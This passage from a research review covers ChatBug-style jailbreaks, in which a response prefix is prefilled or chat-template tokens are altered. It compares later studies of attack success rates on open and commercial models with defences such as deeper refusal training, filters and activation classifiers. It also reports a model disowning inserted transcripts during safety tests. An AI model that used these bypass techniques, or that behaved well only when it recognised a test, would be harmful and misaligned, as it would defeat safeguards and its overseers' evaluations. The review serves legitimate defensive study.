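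Later tests showed limits to the protection. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemma model trained this way 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the maximum in the Llama-2 training. The model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. The untrained model almost never refused, so this was a large improvement, but a determined attacker would still often succeed. The protection was also easily lost, as just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions cut refusals after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%.

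Zhang and colleagues' evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed. They write that the method often makes models reject harmless requests at double-digit rates, and they report an increase for Llama-2. In their figures for Gemma, however, refusals did not increase. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that contain alarming words, the trained model refused 12.8% and the original 14.0%.

Training in stages may extend the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this approach suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100, and improved resistance to supplied openings.

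Brugere and colleagues used a variant of Qi's method as one part of INSEP, a defence mainly against people who edit a model's weights to remove its refusals. During training they drew an opening at random from a pool of 86, and they tested with openings outside that pool. The harm score with a supplied opening, averaged over eight models, fell from 0.339 to 0.036.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also measured unnecessary refusals and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On a Qwen model with seven billion weights, unnecessary refusals rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 78%. The full method reduced the harm score on this attack from 0.101 to 0.022. Without the varied openings, the score was 0.062, so they account for only part of the improvement.

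Both methods trained the model to preserve its normal answers while it learned to refuse, and both kept most of its measured usefulness. The Vicuna run did not include training to preserve normal answers. Making a model resist supplied openings probably does reduce its usefulness somewhat, but the ChatBug experiment is a poor guide to how much.

### Refusing in every template

Format mismatch has received less attention. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen et al., 2026) suggests training on many templates instead of one, with varied role labels and separators, but leaves testing this to future work.

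*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test, although it studies a different problem. An attacker fine-tunes a model on a useful skill but includes harmful examples that destroy its refusals. The developer wants to restore the refusals and keep the skill, without knowing which template the attacker used. The method trains the damaged model to match the token probabilities of the original safe model on harmful requests, and those of a copy of the damaged model, which still has the skill, on ordinary tasks.

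In one test, training a Llama-2 model to write database queries damaged its safety, and it answered 62.1% of harmful requests. After the repair, it answered 2.4% when prompted in its own template, and its query score rose from 0.611 to 0.626. A competing method reduced harmful answers to 6.3% but lowered the query score to 0.358, so the effect of restoring safety on task performance depends heavily on the method.

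The method is only partly "template-robust", the term used in the paper's subtitle. When the researchers switched the repaired model to a minimal template, it answered 19.7% of harmful requests. The original, undamaged Llama-2 model answered 1.7% in its own template and 18.6% in the minimal one. As one should expect from imitation, the repair restored the original model's safety along with its weakness to a changed template, so it doesn't fix format mismatch.

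### Filters outside the model

A company that runs its own model can also check requests and replies with a separate filter, or stop users from writing the start of a reply, as some providers have since done. Jiang and colleagues believe filters could be effective against ChatBug, but say developers use them less often because they add delay and block harmless content.

ChatBug did not test any filters. If it had used Llama Guard 2 as the filter, every attack would by definition have scored zero on the paper's stricter measure, because that measure relies on the same classifier.

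Zhang and colleagues found that filters caught most harmful answers but also flagged harmless requests. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the newer Llama Guard 4 caught 91% to 95% of cases, and IBM's Granite Guardian caught 96% to almost 100%. But Llama Guard 4 also flagged 13.2% of ordinary MMLU questions, and Granite Guardian flagged 8.6% of the safe requests in XSTest. For a reply of 10,000 tokens, this kind of filter added nearly half a second and needed almost a gigabyte of extra memory.

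Their own alternative uses the chat template. At intervals during a reply, the software briefly inserts the control tokens that normally open the model's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity there. This fits the finding by Leong and colleagues that harm shows up in models' internal activity at these tokens. On Gemma, the classifier caught at least 99.7% of the 500-token cases and flagged at most 1.8% of the questions in each of the eight harmless sets. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. Like any filter, it works only while the operator keeps it on, so it does not stop people who run an open model themselves.

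## Later tests by other researchers and the paper's reception

In April 2026, Shen et al. came closest to repeating the ChatBug tests, running all six attack variants on twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used the same 520 AdvBench requests, and two of their models, Llama-3 and the smallest Llama-2 chat model, were in the original study.

The best variant succeeded on 30.8% of requests to the small Llama-2 model, not far below the 36.4% that Jiang and colleagues got with their best single prefix. On the six larger models, which have at least 13 billion weights, the best variant averaged 22.3%. The averages for all twelve models imply that it averaged about 63% on the six smaller ones.

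Shen et al. give separate results for format mismatch on the smaller models. They also asked each model 1,140 ordinary MMLU questions in the altered format and measured how far its accuracy fell. Their text and table are inconsistent about which substitute template is ChatML and which is Vicuna's, so the last column below gives both success rates without labels.

| Model | Success with tokens removed | Accuracy lost with tokens removed | Success with the two substitutes |
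|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 67.1% | 30.2 points | 5.8%, 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 28.9% | 1.2 points | 1.0%, 4.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73.1% | 6.6 points | 12.9%, 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5% | 7.0 points | 19.4%, 27.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 56.7%, 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8% | 22.7 points | 1.4%, 7.9% |

The Llama results agree fairly well with the original ones. Llama-3 again complied with about two-thirds of requests when its control tokens were left out, and substitute templates again rarely worked on either model.

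The Qwen models behaved differently. Removing the template had little effect on Qwen2.5, while Qwen3 was much more vulnerable to a substitute template than to none. Qwen3's ChatML result looks suspicious, because Qwen's own template uses ChatML's control tokens and switching to ChatML should change very little. Yet Qwen3 answered fewer than 3% of the harmful requests in its normal format and more than 37% with both substitutes. Either the model is sensitive to tiny differences in layout or something went wrong in the test.

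Shen et al. say the ChatBug attacks are too coarse because changing a whole template doesn't reveal which part of it matters and often produces repetitive or meaningless text. Llama-3's 30-point loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test supports the second criticism, but Llama-2 lost only about one point and DeepSeek less than seven. The test may also exaggerate the damage, since a model without a template may carry on writing the question instead of picking an answer. Shen et al. also counted meaningless replies as failures, so the 67.1% success rate for Llama-3 already excludes them. They were promoting a rival attack tuned to each model, so a comparison with six fixed variants was likely to favour it.

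### Response prefixes on newer models

Most later work deals with message overflow. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) builds directly on ChatBug. The researchers tried both a fixed prefix and the request-specific prefixes from AdvBench, using the same 100 requests on three models released between October 2025 and April 2026. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer.

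| Model | Direct request | Fixed prefix | Request-specific prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The test used only 100 requests, so Claude's true rate could be about 5% rather than the measured 1%. Even 5% is far below the 83.1% measured for Claude 2.1 with request-specific prefixes in the original tests. The providers' separate safety filters also differ, so training may not explain the whole gap between Claude and Gemini.

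Brůna and colleagues conclude that request-specific prefixes work better than fixed ones. This is clearly true for DeepSeek, but the five-point difference for Gemini could easily be due to chance. With the fixed prefix, another 22% of DeepSeek's replies began to comply and then broke off.

The researchers improved on ChatBug's scoring by cutting the supplied prefix from each reply before it was judged, so the prefix couldn't count as harmful content. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models under test, judged the replies. One of the researchers scored 100 of its replies by hand, and these scores matched the model's in 92% of cases.

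The researchers also tried supplying harmful reasoning as though the model had written it. This had almost no effect alone, but combined with a prefix it raised the success rate to as much as 99% for Gemini and 76% for DeepSeek, while Claude stayed at 1% or below. They think the reasoning had so little effect alone because it ended with a complete sentence, which a refusal can still naturally follow, whereas the prefix stopped mid-sentence.

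Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested the role of the template more directly. They wrote short passages that imitate the start of a model's reasoning and tried each one at the end of the user's message and at the start of the model's reply. The two inputs differ only in whether the passage comes before or after the control tokens that open the model's turn.

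Across 32 open models, the passage raised the average success rate by 2.8 to 5.0 points when placed in the user's message and by 34.6 to 41.4 points when placed in the reply. This is good evidence that models treat text very differently depending on which side of the control tokens it is on, but it doesn't prove that the tokens are responsible. Text at the start of the reply is also the last text before the model continues, and models tend to give recent text more weight.

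Results varied widely between models. The success rate for Seed-OSS, an open model from ByteDance, rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open model, stayed at 0% on AdvBench when the model reasoned before answering, but reached 35.2% when it didn't.

Li and colleagues also tested commercial models on AdvBench. According to their table, the prefixes raised the success rate from 0.8% to 83.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but their text attributes the Flash figures to Pro. The Flash result is close to the 83% that Brůna and colleagues reported, although the two teams used different prefixes and judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%.

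GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 0.2%, but this is probably weak evidence about the model. Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's interfaces ignore a prefix, meaning a reply opening that the user supplies, and generate a new response. GPT-5.2 may therefore never have continued from the prefix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did accept prefixes, so its low rate is better evidence of resistance.

### Counting 115 attempts

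Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), of the non-profit research group FAR.AI, ran the largest study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 open models on 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They made 115 attempts per request, using five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefix. They found that every model was vulnerable to some degree and that success rates approached 100% for nearly all of them.

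That rate counts a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, so repetition raises it even more than it raised the rate for ChatBug's five-prefix attack. If each attempt worked 4% of the time, independently of the others, 99% of requests would count as successes. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others whatever the prefix. But the rate can still be close to 100% even if most attempts fail.

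For comparison, the researchers made the same number of attempts without a prefix. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so its near-100% rate with prefixes is a smaller increase than it seems. Prefixes had a much clearer effect on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, raising its rate from 23.5% to 89.9%.

A second measure counts only the most successful of the 23 kinds of prefix and still allows five attempts per request. By this measure, attacks on five of the six large recent models had success rates of 74% or more. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at about 32%. A prefix written for that model raised the rate to 54.8%, so its resistance was partly specific to the prefixes in the main test.

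The prefixes most like ChatBug's worked much less well than the best kind, which succeeded on an average of 73.7% of requests across the six models. A generic agreement to help averaged 19.6%, and an agreement that named the request averaged 47.1%. Recent open models therefore seem to resist the simplest prefix better than most of the open models in the ChatBug tests did, although the tests used different requests and judges.

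Struppek and colleagues also counted a reply as a success if the model wrote harmful content in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. This is reasonable for an open model, because the user can read the reasoning. They found that such content was often well organised, with step-by-step instructions or working code. Including these replies gives higher success rates than counting only final answers would.

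Li and colleagues used the same rule and published a breakdown for nine reasoning models on SORRY-Bench. With their stronger prefix, 32.5% of replies contained harmful content somewhere, but only 16.6% had it in the final answer. They noticed that their judge sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

Neither study found that larger models generally resist prefixes better. The drop from about 63% to 22% on larger models in the tests by Shen et al. may therefore reflect the model families they chose. Six fixed variants might also be too few to expose a weakness that 115 attempts would find.

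### Changes to commercial services

Anthropic once recommended prefill to developers. According to its current API reference, models without prefill support return an error if a request ends with a partial reply. Brůna and colleagues report that the company also lists prefill susceptibility among its evaluation criteria. They sent their own findings to the affected providers on 20 May 2026, and they caution that a provider can block one way of setting the start of the reply and leave another available.

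Users of commercial models have less control over the chat template than some had in 2024. Shen et al. could not change it on any of the five commercial models they tried, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their own attack, placed in the user's message instead, still had success rates of 80% to 100%.

A model can also learn to abandon an opening it didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that each model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and recorded whether the model returned to its usual answer and whether, when asked, it could tell that it hadn't written the text.

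Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never denied writing text that was its own. Recognising an insertion was partly separate from resisting it. When the researchers supplied about the first 25 words of an answer, Opus recognised the insertion but still went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual answer without recognising the insertion.

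Brůna and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance fits with this kind of awareness. Wang and colleagues' results give that idea little support, because recognition and resistance were almost uncorrelated across the models they tested (r = 0.08). Wang and colleagues chose harmless questions, since a model can reject a harmful opening simply because it is harmful.

A model's awareness that text was inserted also creates a problem for safety testing, since many tests insert text to see whether a model will continue bad behaviour. In one such test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted transcripts. If it then behaves well, testers can't be sure it would also behave well after misbehaving on its own. The researchers had no examples of the model's own misbehaviour, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown those.

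The newest model in any of these studies is DeepSeek V4 Flash, from April 2026, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Catalogues, disclosure and citations

Security companies noticed ChatBug within weeks. A threat roundup for July 2024, now on the website of Cisco (2024), lists it first. The roundup uses categories from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and classifies ChatBug as prompt injection but several similar attacks as jailbreaks. It also includes success rates of up to 100%, a figure based on searching responses for refusal phrases.

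Two vulnerability catalogues list ChatBug. Promptfoo's entry, *Chat Template Jailbreak*, gives no severity rating and lists independent reproduction as "not documented", a gap that the tests by Shen et al. on Llama-2 and Llama-3 now partly fill. *MAI-2024-0029* (2026), from the security company Mend.io, gives a severity of 8.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws. This looks too high as a general rating, because it is based on an attack having no special requirements, whereas ChatBug needs a permissive interface. The same entry also gives a score of only 5.2 on a scale for AI systems.

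Jiang and colleagues promised to disclose the weakness to service providers, to OWASP (a non-profit that publishes software security guidance) and through CVE (the main public register of software vulnerabilities). No CVE or OWASP entry naming ChatBug seems to exist, and Promptfoo says its own identifier is not a CVE number. The researchers may have contacted providers privately, though the paper's code repository doesn't mention it.

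The paper doesn't seem to have any public peer reviews, so the evidence of its reception among researchers comes from later papers. Shen et al. used ChatBug as a baseline and called it the only earlier jailbreak technique based on chat templates. Li et al. cited it among attacks that exploit special tokens. Brůna et al. treated it as one of their two closest predecessors, but described only its response prefixes and left out format mismatch.

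Struppek and colleagues don't cite ChatBug at all. They rightly credit the attack to Vega and colleagues, as do Wang and colleagues.
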